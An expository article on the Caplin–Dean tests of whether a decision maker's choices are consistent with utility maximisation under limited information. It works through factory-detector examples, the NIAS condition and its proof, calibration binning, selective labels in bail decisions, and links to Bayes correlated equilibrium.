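# Testable implications of utility maximisation for machine decisions: the Caplin–Dean framework

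## Explaining choices by information and a known utility function

The Caplin–Dean framework is a set of tests from economics of whether a decision maker maximises a known utility function given limited information. It is named after the economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, though others, including Daniel Martin and Philip Marx, supplied important parts. Economists built the tests for human subjects and later applied them to machine-learning systems. The tests require a record of what the decision maker chose and what was true each time, but no knowledge of what it saw, remembered or computed before choosing.

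A detector that scans metal parts for cracks on a factory line will now and then flag a sound part. The scan may be too coarse to tell a crack from a harmless scratch, in which case flagging doubtful parts may be the best policy. Or the scan may be good enough, but the rule that turns scans into flags may be a bad one. An engineer would fix the first problem with a better sensor and the second by moving a threshold. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) likewise ask how far people's apparent mistakes reflect irrationality, and how far they reflect a rational trade-off between the cost of information and its benefit.

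### Terms

The *state* is the fact that affects the payoff and that the decision maker may not know, in this case whether the part is cracked or sound. The *actions* are to flag the part or to pass it. A *utility function* assigns a number $u(a,\omega)$ to each pair of action $a$ and state $\omega$. Engineers more often use a *loss function*, which is a utility function with the sign reversed, so minimising loss is the same as maximising utility. Suppose the factory loses 1 when the detector flags a sound part, because somebody has to inspect it by hand, and 4 when the detector passes a cracked part. Correct decisions incur no loss.

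The *prior*, $\mu$, gives the probabilities of the states before any scan. If one part in ten has a crack, the prior probability of a crack is 0.1. A *signal* is whatever the decision maker learns about the case at hand, say a strong or a weak echo. An *information structure* is a rule giving the probability of each signal in each state. Suppose that 80% of cracked parts and 10% of sound parts return a strong echo. A typical run of 1,000 parts then looks like this:

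| | Strong echo | Weak echo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the signal. If $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ is the probability of signal $s$ in state $\omega$, the *posterior*, meaning the probabilities of the states once the signal is in, is

$$\gamma(\omega)=\frac{\mu(\omega)\,\pi(s\mid\omega)}{\sum_{\omega'}\mu(\omega')\,\pi(s\mid\omega')}.$$

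After a strong echo, the probability of a crack is 80/170, or about 0.47. After a weak one, it is 20/830, or about 0.024. Weighted by how often each arises, these two posteriors average to the prior of 0.1, as they must under any information structure. An information structure can therefore also be described as a distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior, which is how Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) set up their models in *Modeling Machine Learning*. This description is often more convenient because it leaves out the physics of echoes and keeps only their value as evidence.

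The *expected utility* of an action is its average utility, weighted by the posterior:

$$\sum_{\omega}\gamma(\omega)\,u(a,\omega).$$

After a strong echo, the expected loss is 0.53 from flagging the part and 1.88 from passing it. After a weak echo, it is 0.98 from flagging and 0.10 from passing. The best policy is therefore to flag on strong echoes and pass on weak ones, or more generally to flag whenever the probability of a crack exceeds 0.2. More than half of the parts flagged under this policy (90 of 170) are sound, but no other policy based on these echoes has a lower expected loss.

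### Revealed preference with the unknown moved

The engineer knew the echoes, but an outside observer has only the flags, the truth about each part and the factory's losses, and must ask whether any information structure would make the flags sensible. Economists developed a method for such questions, called revealed preference, to study shoppers. Paul Samuelson in 1938 and Sydney Afriat in 1967 asked which purchases some utility function could explain. The observer has a finite list of prices and baskets, and no access to the shopper's tastes. A utility function *rationalises* the list if every basket bought has at least as much utility as any other the same money could have bought. For some lists, no sensible utility function does this. If a shopper buys basket A on a day when B is cheaper, and B on a day when A is cheaper, each basket would have to be better than the other.

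Echenique (2019), in *New developments in revealed preference theory*, explains how Afriat's theorem turns this observation into a complete test. The test also rules out longer loops, in which each next basket was affordable when the shopper bought the one before, and the first basket was strictly cheaper than the last when the shopper bought the last. If the list contains no such loop, some utility function explains it. Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'*, credit Afriat with finding the first necessary and sufficient conditions on a finite data set. The theorem restricts tastes in one way, by assuming that some slightly different basket is always better. Without this assumption, indifference between all baskets could explain any purchases, so the theory would rule nothing out.

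In the Caplin–Dean framework, the observer knows the utility function and has to infer the decision maker's information. Without further restrictions this theory would also be untestable because, as Caplin and Martin (2011) point out in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*, some distorted perception will rationalise any pattern of behaviour. For example, a detector that flagged only sound parts would be choosing optimally if it mistook every sound part for a cracked one. Caplin and Martin exclude such explanations by assuming rational expectations, which means that the decision maker may perceive very little but understands how its perceptions relate statistically to the consequences of its choices. In the terms above, its posteriors follow by Bayes' rule from the true prior and the true frequencies of the signals.

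This is a strong assumption. Caplin and Martin defend it as the end result of trial and error in a familiar environment, and they acknowledge that their model leaves that process out. For an algorithm, the obvious candidate for the missing process is training on labelled cases, but whether training is enough to satisfy the assumption needs to be tested.

The analyst needs to know the utility and the truth because choices alone don't show whether a person failed to perceive a difference or didn't care about it. Someone who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may have trouble telling them apart, or may perceive the difference perfectly and hardly care. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak made this point in 1960, and Caplin (2016) starts from it in a review of the field, *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. In Caplin's example, a person takes an orange when an apple was also on offer.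 The choice is evidence that the person prefers the orange only if they noticed the apple.

### Three claims about a system's choices

With the losses fixed, the weakest claim about a system is that it *acts optimally on what it knows*, wherever that knowledge came from and however poor it is. Data can refute even this claim. Suppose the factory's losses were reversed, with 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed crack, and the detector still flagged the same 170 parts. Flagging them would give a total loss of 360, compared with 80 for passing them all. No information could justify those flags, because if flagging had been the best response to each signal that led to it, it would also have been at least as good as passing on average across the 170 parts.

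The other two claims concern where the information came from. Suppose the detector has a slow scan as well as the quick one, and the slow scan returns a strong echo from 95% of cracked parts and only 5% of sound ones. Under the original losses, errors cost the factory 170 per 1,000 parts with the quick scan and 65 with the slow scan. Suppose also that the detector works in two plants, and every error costs ten times as much in one of them, so the figures there are 1,700 and 650.

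One claim is that the system used the best information it could get. Economists call this *capacity-constrained learning*. The system has a fixed set of feasible information structures and uses whichever gives the highest expected utility. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin et al., 2025) derives the implications for observed choices. The claim is false if the detector uses the slow scan in the high-stakes plant and the quick scan in the low-stakes plant, because the slow scan was evidently feasible and would have saved 105 per 1,000 parts in the low-stakes plant.

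The remaining claim, *costly learning*, is that the system balanced information against its cost. The same detector passes this test, because any extra cost of the slow scan between 105 and 1,050 per 1,000 parts makes it worth using at high stakes but not at low ones. If the detector instead used the slow scan at low stakes and the quick scan at high stakes, no cost could explain both choices. The extra cost would have to be at most 105 in the low-stakes plant and at least 1,050 in the high-stakes plant. Yet within each plant, the detector could still be acting optimally on the information it gets from the echoes.

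As the example suggests, the three claims are nested. Capacity-constrained learning is the special case of costly learning in which, as Caplin and colleagues put it, a feasible structure costs nothing and any other has an infinite cost. Costly learning implies acting optimally on the information acquired. A system that passes one test therefore passes every weaker one, so a system that fails the weakest fails all three.

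The nesting shows, however, only when the observer can compare more than one *decision problem*, that is, more than one set of actions or losses. With a single loss function, the observer can always claim that the system could have had no other information, so the two claims about learning add nothing to the claim about acting. With several problems, the claims about learning do add a restriction, because the same feasible set or the same cost function must explain the choices in all of them. If the cost function could differ for each loss function, the theory could explain any pattern of learning.

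### What an "as if" explanation asserts

All three are *as if* claims about a system's behaviour. Caplin and colleagues defend this way of modelling by pointing to the complexity of modern systems. One can simply describe the steps of the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimisation problems. But one may understand each component of a modern neural network and still have no tractable account of the whole, and the custom additions in commercial systems make such an account even harder to give. Caplin and colleagues therefore ask whether the system's behaviour matches a simplified model that a person can solve. To answer this, they use a *representation theorem*, which states that the data meet a certain condition exactly when some model in a given class could have produced them.

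The complexity argument is a good reason to want a simple description, but it is not evidence that the description resembles the mechanism. A successful explanation means only that there is at least one information structure, and where needed a cost, under which the observed choices are optimal. The system need not contain anything like a signal, apply Bayes' rule, or represent the losses internally. Caplin and Martin say that the set of mental states in their own model need not be an accurate picture of the decision maker's mind. Likewise, Caplin and colleagues use the term *pseudo-costs* for the information costs that would explain an algorithm's choices, and warn that these may bear no relation to the resources a computer uses.

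More than one explanation may fit the same choices. The 170 flags fit a detector that distinguishes only strong and weak echoes. They also fit a detector that receives loud echoes from 50 parts, of which 40 have cracks, and moderate echoes from another 120, of which 40 have cracks. The probability of a crack is 0.8 in the loud group and 0.33 in the moderate one. Both exceed the threshold of 0.2, so the better-informed detector also flags all 170 parts, producing the same record of flags and cracks. The same record could even come from a detector that identifies every crack without error but uses that information badly, flagging 90 sound parts and passing 20 cracked ones. Data that pass the test can therefore be explained without bad judgement, but they do not show that the judgement was good.

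A failure is more informative, since it rules out every information structure, including those nobody has thought of. But this holds only if the observer has the right utility function and the decision maker draws the right conclusions from its signals.

Economists have long argued over how literally to take this language. Isaac, in lecture notes on consumer theory, quotes Samuelson's hope in 1938 of freeing the subject "from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, disputes the picture of the young Samuelson that such lines encouraged. He argues that by about the middle of 1938 Samuelson had settled on an *ordinal* view, in which the theory keeps utility numbers but uses them only to rank the options.

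### Where the results come from

The account of information is the oldest part. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that two natural definitions of a more informative experiment agree. Under the statistical definition, the less informative experiment is equivalent to the other with noise added. Under the economic definition, every decision maker does at least as well with the more informative experiment, whatever their utility function. For example, turning about 16% of the strong echoes in the detector's slow scan into weak ones, and about 6% of the weak echoes into strong ones, gives exactly the error rates of the quick scan. So no loss function could make the quick scan preferable, except through its cost. Many pairs of experiments cannot be ranked this way, because each is better for some purposes.

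The idea that ignorance can be a sensible choice came into economics separately. According to Caplin's review, George Stigler's 1961 theory of search was the first model in which it was optimal to remain ignorant, and the recent literature began with Christopher Sims's work on *rational inattention*, from 1998 on. Sims measured the cost of information by entropy, a quantity from communication theory. Models of this kind assume a particular cost of information, so testing one tests that assumption as well as whether the decision-maker optimises.

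Caplin and Martin derived the condition under which a known utility function and some unspecified information can explain choices. Their 2011 version treated utility as unknown and asked whether any utility function could explain the choices. The published article, *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception* (2015), states how observed choices reveal a Bayesian who maximises expected utility: switching from one action to another every time the first was chosen would not raise utility. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris reached the corresponding result for games, where several players act on private information, and Caplin and colleagues cite both pairs' work for the equivalence they use.

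Caplin and Dean (2014), in the working paper of the same title, adopt the condition on actions, which they credit to Caplin and Martin, and add a second condition that compares information across decision problems. They prove that the two together are necessary and sufficient for choices to be consistent with costly learning under *some* cost function, whatever its form. The proof relies heavily on Blackwell's result, which lets an observer who cannot see the information actually used reason from the least informative structure that fits the choices.

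Caplin, Martin and Marx restated the conditions in terms of losses so that they apply to algorithms, and tested them on a neural network that reads chest X-rays. The mathematics changed little, but the central assumption, that the observer knows the utility function, became easier to justify. An observer can read an algorithm's training loss from its code and change it at will, whereas a person's utility function has to be inferred and can be changed only indirectly, through payments or other incentives. Whether the trained system behaves as though it were minimising the training loss is a separate question.

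## Recording choices together with the truth

An observer who knows the utility function can check a policy by counting. To tell whether a detector would have done better to pass the parts it flagged, the observer needs to know how many of those parts were faulty. The total numbers of flags and faults aren't enough, because they don't determine how many parts were both flagged and faulty. The tests therefore use *joint* frequencies, which give how often each action occurred together with each state.

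Suppose a new detector on the factory line checks 1,000 parts, of which 100 are faulty. It flags 150 parts, and 60 of these are faulty. The observer knows nothing about its sensors. Dividing the four counts by 1,000 gives the joint frequencies:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Passed | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Total | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Economists call a table like this *state-dependent stochastic choice data*. Caplin and Dean instead define it as the probability of each action in each state, which is equivalent if the observer knows the prior. This detector flags 60% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. Multiplying these rates by the prior probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, gives the top row.

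Each row gives the *revealed posterior* of an action, which is the frequency of each state among the cases where the decision maker chose it. The revealed posterior probability of a fault is 0.4 for flagged parts and about 0.047 for passed ones. If the detector flags parts after several signals, 0.4 is the average of the posteriors those signals produce, weighted by how often each signal leads to a flag. This average is enough to compare flagging all 150 parts with passing all 150, because expected utility is linear in the probabilities.

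Psychologists recorded choices together with the truth long before economists did. Caplin and Dean trace the practice to the Weber–Fechner laws, which describe how large a difference between two stimuli must be before people notice it. In the laboratory, the experimenter sets the state and so knows the truth. Rehbeck (2023) points out in *Revealed Bayesian expected utility with limited data* that such data are hard to get elsewhere. Caplin and colleagues list sports and quality control among the exceptions.

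Machine learning is a further exception, because the standard way of evaluating a classifier produces exactly this table. The evaluator runs the system on $N$ labelled cases, records the prediction $a_n$ and the true outcome $y_n$ for each, and counts:

$$P(a,y)=\frac{1}{N}\,\#\{n : a_n=a \text{ and } y_n=y\}.$$

For a classifier with two possible outputs, this table is the confusion matrix divided by the number of cases. Caplin and colleagues call it *performance data*. It pools all cases with the same state, so it ignores differences among X-rays that show pneumonia, for example. An analyst could still build a separate table for each age group or type of scanner.

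### What the share flagged leaves open

Many records don't show how often each action was taken in each state. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) considers an analyst who knows how often a decision maker takes each action, but not how often in each state. In its example, the analyst knows how often a judge grants bail, but not how often the judge grants it to defendants who will reoffend. The analyst can then only test whether *some* joint table of actions and states with the right totals is consistent with optimal choice.

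Suppose the factory's observer knows only that the detector flagged 150 parts and that 100 parts were faulty. The number of faulty parts among the flagged ones, $x$, could be anything from 0 to 100. Suppose also that each error of either kind lowers utility by 1. Flagging the 150 parts then loses $150-x$ units of utility, and passing them would have lost $x$, so flagging is at least as good as passing if $x$ is at least 75. Passing the other 850 parts is better than flagging them whatever $x$ is, because at most 100 of them are faulty. The detector's choices are therefore consistent with utility maximisation if $x$ is between 75 and 100. In fact $x$ is 60, so flagging the 150 parts lost 90 units where passing them would have lost 60, and the full table shows that the detector did not maximise utility. An observer who sees only the totals cannot conclude this, because $x$ could be 75 or more.

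The same reasoning gives a general condition. Let $v$ be the share of parts flagged and $m$ the fault rate. Write $p_F$ and $p_P$ for the fault rates among flagged and passed parts. The overall fault rate is their weighted average:

$$m = v\,p_F + (1-v)\,p_P .$$

With equal error costs, flagging is optimal if $p_F\ge\tfrac12$ and passing is optimal if $p_P\le\tfrac12$. The lowest fault rate compatible with both is $v/2$, when half the flagged parts and none of the passed parts are faulty. The highest is $v+(1-v)/2$, when all the flagged parts and half the passed ones are faulty. Everything in between is also possible, so some information structure rationalises the choices if and only if

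$$\frac{v}{2}\;\le\; m\;\le\;\frac{1+v}{2}.$$

At a fault rate of 10%, the right-hand inequality always holds and the left-hand one requires the flagged share to be at most 20% ($v\le 0.2$). The detector flagged 15%, so it passes on this evidence. A detector that picked 150 parts at random would also pass, as would one that flagged 150 sound parts.

The test can still reject some data, depending on the losses. Suppose the loss is 4 for a false alarm and 1 for a missed fault, so that flagging a part is optimal only if the probability of a fault is at least 0.8. The lower limit on $m$ becomes $0.8v$, and the largest flagged share that passes the test is 12.5%. The share of 15% now fails without any joint data. Even if the 150 flagged parts included all 100 faulty ones, the 50 false alarms would give a total loss of 200, compared with 100 for flagging nothing. If the two losses are swapped,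 any share up to 50% passes.

An analyst who doesn't know the fault rate can use the same condition to bound it. When a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad, flagging 15% of cases is consistent with optimal choice only if the fault rate is between 7.5% and 57.5%. Doval and colleagues mostly present their results this way, as the set of priors that would explain the choices under a given utility function.

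Their general theorem covers any finite number of states and actions. Each action has a region of beliefs at which it is optimal. Averaging one belief from each region, weighted by how often the decision maker took the action, gives a prior under which the choices are consistent with utility maximisation, and every such prior arises in this way. If every action the decision maker took is optimal at some belief, these priors form a solid with flat faces. A finite list of linear inequalities therefore describes them completely, and the theorem shows how to find those inequalities.

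For example, suppose a decision maker has to choose the one of three actions that matches the state, there are three possible states, and each action is taken a third of the time. Each action is optimal only if its matching state has a probability of at least 1/3 when the action is taken, so each state must have a prior probability of at least 1/9. The prior probabilities of any two states can also differ by at most 1/2. These conditions are sufficient here, and Doval and colleagues write out similar ones for every problem with up to three states. With four or more states, such conditions are still necessary but may not be sufficient. Complete explicit lists are then available for certain classes of utility function, which include every problem with two actions.

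Rehbeck gives another characterisation of optimal choice for data that do not record the state with each choice. The choices are not optimal if some rule for switching actions, possibly a random one, would raise expected utility under every information structure consistent with the data.

Both approaches require the utility function. If the analyst sees only action frequencies and can choose both the prior and the utility function, no data could refute the claim that the choices are optimal. As Doval and colleagues remark, the analyst can always choose the two so that the decision maker is indifferent, at the prior, between all the actions it took. Learning nothing and choosing at random would then be optimal, and random choice can produce any frequencies. In the factory, the same problem arises even if the analyst knows the fault rate. If that rate is 10%, and a missed fault carries a loss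 of 9 and a false alarm a loss of 1, then flagging and passing both have an expected loss of 0.9, so any share flagged is optimal. Joint data can restrict even an unknown utility function, because they show how the distribution of states differs between actions.

### Scores, test sets and labels

The detector has only two actions, but many classifiers output a continuous score. Such scores rarely repeat, so each row of the table would contain a single case, and every revealed posterior would be 0 or 1. Almost any system would fail on such a table, because raising a score of 0.7 to 1 always looks like an improvement if the one part with that score was faulty. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) makes a similar point about *calibration*, the agreement between scores and observed frequencies. Only a classifier that is always certain and always right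 is perfectly calibrated when judged case by case. The usual remedy is to group similar scores into bins, for example by rounding them or by splitting the sample into tenths by score.

Wide bins can produce a false pass. Suppose the loss function rewards scores that equal the true probability of a fault. A detector gives a score of 0.3 to 100 parts, of which 50 are faulty, and 0.5 to another 100, of which 30 are faulty. Both scores are wrong by 0.2. But if the analyst puts all 200 parts in one bin, the average score and the fault rate are both 0.4, so the errors cancel out. This is why calibration error measured with fixed bins is a lower bound on the true error, as *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) notes.

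Narrow bins have the opposite problem, because each contains too few cases to distinguish an error from chance. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, analyses this trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities. In one example with 5,000 cases, the forecast errors alternate in direction through 50 cycles. A few wide bins hide these errors almost entirely. With more than 303 bins, 5,000 cases are too few to guarantee that the combined risk of a false alarm and a missed error is at most 10%.

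Rounding can also cause a false failure. If a detector gives a score of 0.04 to a group of parts of which 4% are faulty, and the analyst rounds the score to 0, the rounded score is too low even though the original was correct.

How much the choice of bins matters varies from case to case. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) measured the calibration of the language model GPT-5.2 on a set of exam questions and found differences of up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's stated confidences fell on a few values such as 95 and 100. According to *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025), changing the number of bins can reverse which of two predictors looks better calibrated. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), by contrast, the average error of a model's published confidences ranged from 0.133 to 0.156 under five binning rules,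 but two recalibrated versions did better under all five. An analyst should therefore try several rules before trusting a result. An analyst can also avoid bins by testing the decisions that follow from the scores, such as flagging everything above 0.5, but Caplin and colleagues prefer scores because they give stronger tests.

Caplin and colleagues follow standard practice and use a *held-out* test set, drawn from the same population as the training data but not used in training. On the training data itself, a detector that had memorised the labels would flag exactly the faulty parts and pass the test under any sensible losses, however badly it handled new parts.

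A held-out set can still mislead if its mix of cases is wrong. Evaluators sometimes add examples of a rare class to get enough of them. Suppose half the parts in the test set are faulty, and the detector still flags 60% of faulty parts and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 parts it flags 350, of which 300 are faulty. The revealed posterior for flagged parts rises from 0.4 to 0.86, so a detector that should fail the test under equal costs passes it. The wrong mix can also make a correct decision look like a mistake. Among the 650 passed parts, 200 are faulty, or 31%. If a missed fault costs four times as much as a false alarm, passing parts with that fault rate is a mistake. On the real production line, under 5% of passed parts are faulty, so passing them is the right decision. Reweighting the two columns to the true fault rate removes the problem, provided the added faults are typical.

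Wrong labels can also distort the verdict in either direction. If 90 of the 150 flagged parts were faulty but the inspector overlooked 30 of them, the record would show only 60 faulty parts, and a sensible detector would fail the test under equal costs. If instead 60 were faulty, but the inspector saw the flags, trusted them and marked 20 sound parts as faulty, the record would show 80 faulty parts, and a detector that should fail would pass. Errors that depend on the system's own output in this way are particularly hard to notice because they make the system look better.

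Caplin and colleagues make the standard assumption that the labels in their X-ray data are correct, and say that their approach could allow for uncertainty about them. One can partly check the labels by repeating the analysis on the cases where a second labeller agrees. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* does this for labels made by a language model. An independent model gave the same label for 1,028 of 1,065 items, and restricting the analysis to those items lowered the calibration error only from 0.143 to 0.138. But this check cannot detect mistakes that both labellers make.

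### Outcomes seen only for some decisions

Sometimes part of the table is missing. If the factory opens only the flagged parts, it learns that 60 of the 150 were faulty, but not how many of the 850 passed parts were. The observer can still test the flags against known losses, because that comparison uses only the top row. If the two kinds of error carry equal losses, the passes make sense as long as no more than 425 of the 850 parts are faulty, so the observer cannot show that they were mistaken without some bound on the number of hidden faults.

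Rambachan's (2022) *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* tackles this problem, known as *selective labels*, for New York City judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The judge must predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. The record shows which released defendants appeared, but nobody can observe what the detained ones would have done. The researcher also doesn't know how the judge weighs the two possible errors, or what the judge learned in the courtroom. Rambachan allows the judge to have any private information. He also lets the weights vary with some recorded characteristics, such as race or age, but assumes that the others, such as the defendant's prior record, affect only the judge's prediction.

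These assumptions lead to a simple test. Among defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect the weights, a judge with accurate beliefs detains those whose risk is above some threshold and releases those below it. So no group of released defendants should fail to appear at a higher rate than any group of detained defendants could have. If 50% of the defendants a judge released from one group failed to appear, while at most 45% of those the judge detained from another group would have, no threshold or private information can explain both sets of decisions.

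The upper limit of 45% could come from comparing judges. New York assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each courtroom and shift, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants, and 18 of them fail to appear. If all 10 detained defendants would also have failed to appear, the total would be 28, so 28 is the most that could fail to appear in a group like this. A strict judge releases 60 out of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of them fail to appear. At most 18 of the 40 defendants the strict judge detained would therefore have failed to appear, which is 45%.

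Rambachan proves that without a limit of this kind, no record could refute the claim that the judge predicts accurately, because every detained defendant might have failed to appear if released, and the judge might have known this. The claim also cannot be refuted if every recorded characteristic may affect the weights, as long as the limits allow the detained defendants in each group to be at least as risky as the released ones.

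Filling the gap by assuming that detained defendants are as risky as released ones with the same record can understate their risk, because the judge may have noticed something in the courtroom and detained the riskier ones. In that case, the judge would seem to have detained safe people and might fail the test because they had used good information.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases between November 2008 and November 2013, 243,118 cases in all. Splitting defendants by every recorded characteristic, even in yes-or-no form, would have left only about four cases per group, so they too had to use bins. They predicted each defendant's risk from other judges' cases and sorted defendants into ten bands by predicted risk.

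At least 20% of the judges failed the test under several assumptions about which characteristics affect the weights. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants. Rambachan and Ludwig caution that a failure could mean that the judge predicted inaccurately or that the assumption about which characteristics affect the weights is wrong. A judge who cared about family circumstances missing from the record could fail without making a prediction mistake, if those circumstances also affected the risk of failing to appear.

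## Testing whether actions are optimal given some information

With a full table of actions and states and a known utility function, an observer can test whether a system acts optimally on what it knows by doing a few sums. For each action the system took, the observer adds up the utility it brought and the utility each alternative would have brought in the same cases. If no alternative would have done better, the choices satisfy *No Improving Action Switches*, or NIAS. In terms of the joint frequencies, the condition is

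$$\sum_{\omega}P(a,\omega)\,u(a,\omega)\;\ge\;\sum_{\omega}P(a,\omega)\,u(b,\omega)$$

for every action $a$ in the data and every available action $b$. Both sides cover the cases where the system took $a$, and only the action differs. Dividing both sides by the share of cases with action $a$ turns the joint frequencies into the revealed posterior. NIAS therefore means that each action is optimal at its own revealed posterior, which is how Caplin and Dean state it.

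If the task is to guess which of two states is true, and every correct guess earns the same reward, NIAS only requires each guess to be right at least as often as it is wrong. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* checks this in an experiment by Mark Dean and Nathaniel Neligh, whose participants saw 100 red and blue balls and said whether 49 or 51 were red. At the lowest reward, participants guessed 49 correctly in 37% of rounds and wrongly in 20%. They guessed 51 correctly in 30% of rounds and wrongly in 13%. A third of the guesses were wrong, but the data satisfy NIAS because participants would not have earned more by changing every guess of 49 to 51, or every guess of 51 to 49.

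In a pilot experiment by Caplin and Martin, 25 subjects chose among three options, each a sum of 20 numbers, and had to pick the largest. When told that the first option had a 45% chance of being the largest, they chose it in 72% of rounds, and it was the largest in 55% of those. The other two options were also the largest in more than half of the rounds in which subjects chose them. No alternative could have been right more often, so these choices also satisfy NIAS if all that matters is picking the largest sum.

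### The proof in both directions

NIAS holds if and only if some information structure rationalises the choices.

Suppose first that the decision maker acts optimally on some information. Signal $s$ arises with probability $Q(s)$ and leads to the posterior $\gamma_s$, after which the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $q(a\mid s)$. If it ever takes $a$ after $s$, then $a$ must be at least as good as any alternative $b$ at that posterior:

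$$\sum_{\omega}\gamma_s(\omega)\,[u(a,\omega)-u(b,\omega)]\;\ge\;0 .$$

Now multiply each of these inequalities by $Q(s)\,q(a\mid s)$, which is how often the signal arises and leads to $a$, and add them up over all signals. The cases with action $a$ and state $\omega$ all come from these signals, so

$$P(a,\omega)=\sum_s Q(s)\,q(a\mid s)\,\gamma_s(\omega),$$

and the sum is exactly the NIAS inequality. The argument works because expected utility is linear in beliefs. The revealed posterior is an average of beliefs at which $a$ was optimal, so $a$ must also be optimal at the average.

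For the other direction, suppose the table satisfies NIAS but nobody knows what the decision maker saw. We can construct an information structure with one signal $s_a$ for each action taken. In each state, let this signal arise as often as the decision maker took action $a$ in that state:

$$\pi(s_a\mid\omega)=\frac{P(a,\omega)}{\mu(\omega)} .$$

By Bayes' rule, the posterior after $s_a$ is the revealed posterior of $a$, and NIAS guarantees that $a$ is optimal at that posterior. So a decision maker who receives these signals and always takes the matching action acts optimally and produces exactly the observed table.

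Caplin and Martin make this argument in a 2011 draft, with one "mental state" for each action. They call the condition No Improving Switches, a name economists now use for a stronger condition on information. Caplin and Dean add that the constructed structure is the least informative one that fits the data, meaning that any other that fits can be turned into it by adding noise.

### Wholesale switches

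Caplin and Martin call the switches in NIAS *wholesale* because they replace an action everywhere the decision maker took it. A decision maker might also gain by replacing the action after some signals and keeping it after others, but an observer who cannot see the signals cannot tell whether such a selective switch was possible.

For example, suppose a missed fault costs the factory five times as much as a false alarm. Flagging a part is then right if the probability of a fault is at least one in six. The detector from the previous section flagged 150 of 1,000 parts, and 60 of those were faulty. Perhaps 100 of the flagged parts returned a loud echo, of which 55 were faulty, and 50 returned a faint echo, of which 5 were faulty. Flagging the faint ones is then a mistake, because, counting each false alarm as a loss of 1, it loses 45 where passing them would lose 25. But the table would look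 the same if all 150 parts had returned identical echoes, and then flagging them all would be right. In both cases, passing all 150 parts instead would raise the loss from 90 to 300, so the detector satisfies NIAS whether or not it makes the mistake.

### The detector's verdict

If a false alarm costs 1, the detector's joint frequencies from the previous section give these average losses per part scanned:

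| Cost of a missed fault | Action taken | Loss as chosen | Loss after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flag | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Pass | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| 5 | Flag | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Pass | 0.20 | 0.81 |

If a missed fault and a false alarm cost the same, the detector fails the test because of its flags, as the previous section found. If a missed fault costs five times as much, neither switch raises expected utility, so the detector passes. It would pass at any ratio between 1.5 and about 20. The detector made the same choices in both cases, so we can call it rational or irrational only relative to a utility function, which here means what the two errors cost.

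Whether the detector passes the test also depends on which actions are available. Suppose the factory can run a perfectly accurate second scan for 0.3 per part, and a missed fault still costs 5. Scanning the flagged parts again would cost 0.045 per part on the line, half the loss from flagging them. The detector now fails the test, although it passed when the only options were to flag a part or let it through.

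With only two actions, we can reach the same verdict by comparing the system with two blind policies, always flagging and always passing. Always passing differs from the detector's policy only on the parts the detector flagged, so it does better exactly when switching those flags to passes is an improvement. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the detector's average loss is 0.13 per part, and the average loss from passing everything is 0.10. Caplin and Martin show that a system satisfying NIAS does at least as well as every blind policy.

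With three or more actions, a system can beat the blind policies and still fail NIAS. Suppose a system classifies 300 parts into three equally common types and gets 170 right. Always guessing the same type would get only 100 right. But of the 90 parts the system classified as type 3, 60 were type 1 and 30 were type 3. Guessing type 1 for all 90 would have been better, so the system fails NIAS.

This kind of failure is easy to repair because, as Caplin and colleagues point out, one line of code at the end of a program could make the improving switch. With equal costs, the repaired detector would pass the parts it used to flag, so it would pass every part on the line, like a detector with no sensors. It would then satisfy NIAS and lose 0.10 instead of 0.13. NIAS only requires a system to make good use of whatever information it has, so a system with no information can satisfy it.

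### The same inequalities in game theory

Bergemann and Morris found the corresponding result for games. They asked what players might do if an analyst knows their payoffs but not their information, and built on Robert Aumann's (1974) *correlated equilibrium*. In one interpretation of Aumann's idea, a mediator privately recommends an action to each player, and no player can gain by doing something else. In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) allow the recommendations to depend on a state that the players do not know, and call the result a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*. These equilibria are exactly the outcomes that can arise if players have some given information and may also receive further signals.

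*Obedience* is the requirement that every player be willing to follow every recommendation. In Bergemann and Morris's version (*Information Design*, 2019), a player compares the recommended action with each alternative, weighting the payoffs by how often the recommendation arises with each state and each combination of other players' actions. With one player who starts with only the prior, obedience is the same as NIAS. The proofs are similar too. The analyst can relabel any message a player receives with the action it leads to, just as the proof of NIAS uses one signal per action. Doval and colleagues also trace the one-player result to earlier work by Roger Myerson and by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

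Bergemann and Morris mainly use the inequalities to find which outcomes are possible and which of them someone who controls the information could bring about, whereas Caplin and Martin use them to test choices already made. But the set of possible outcomes also shows how much behaviour NIAS allows.

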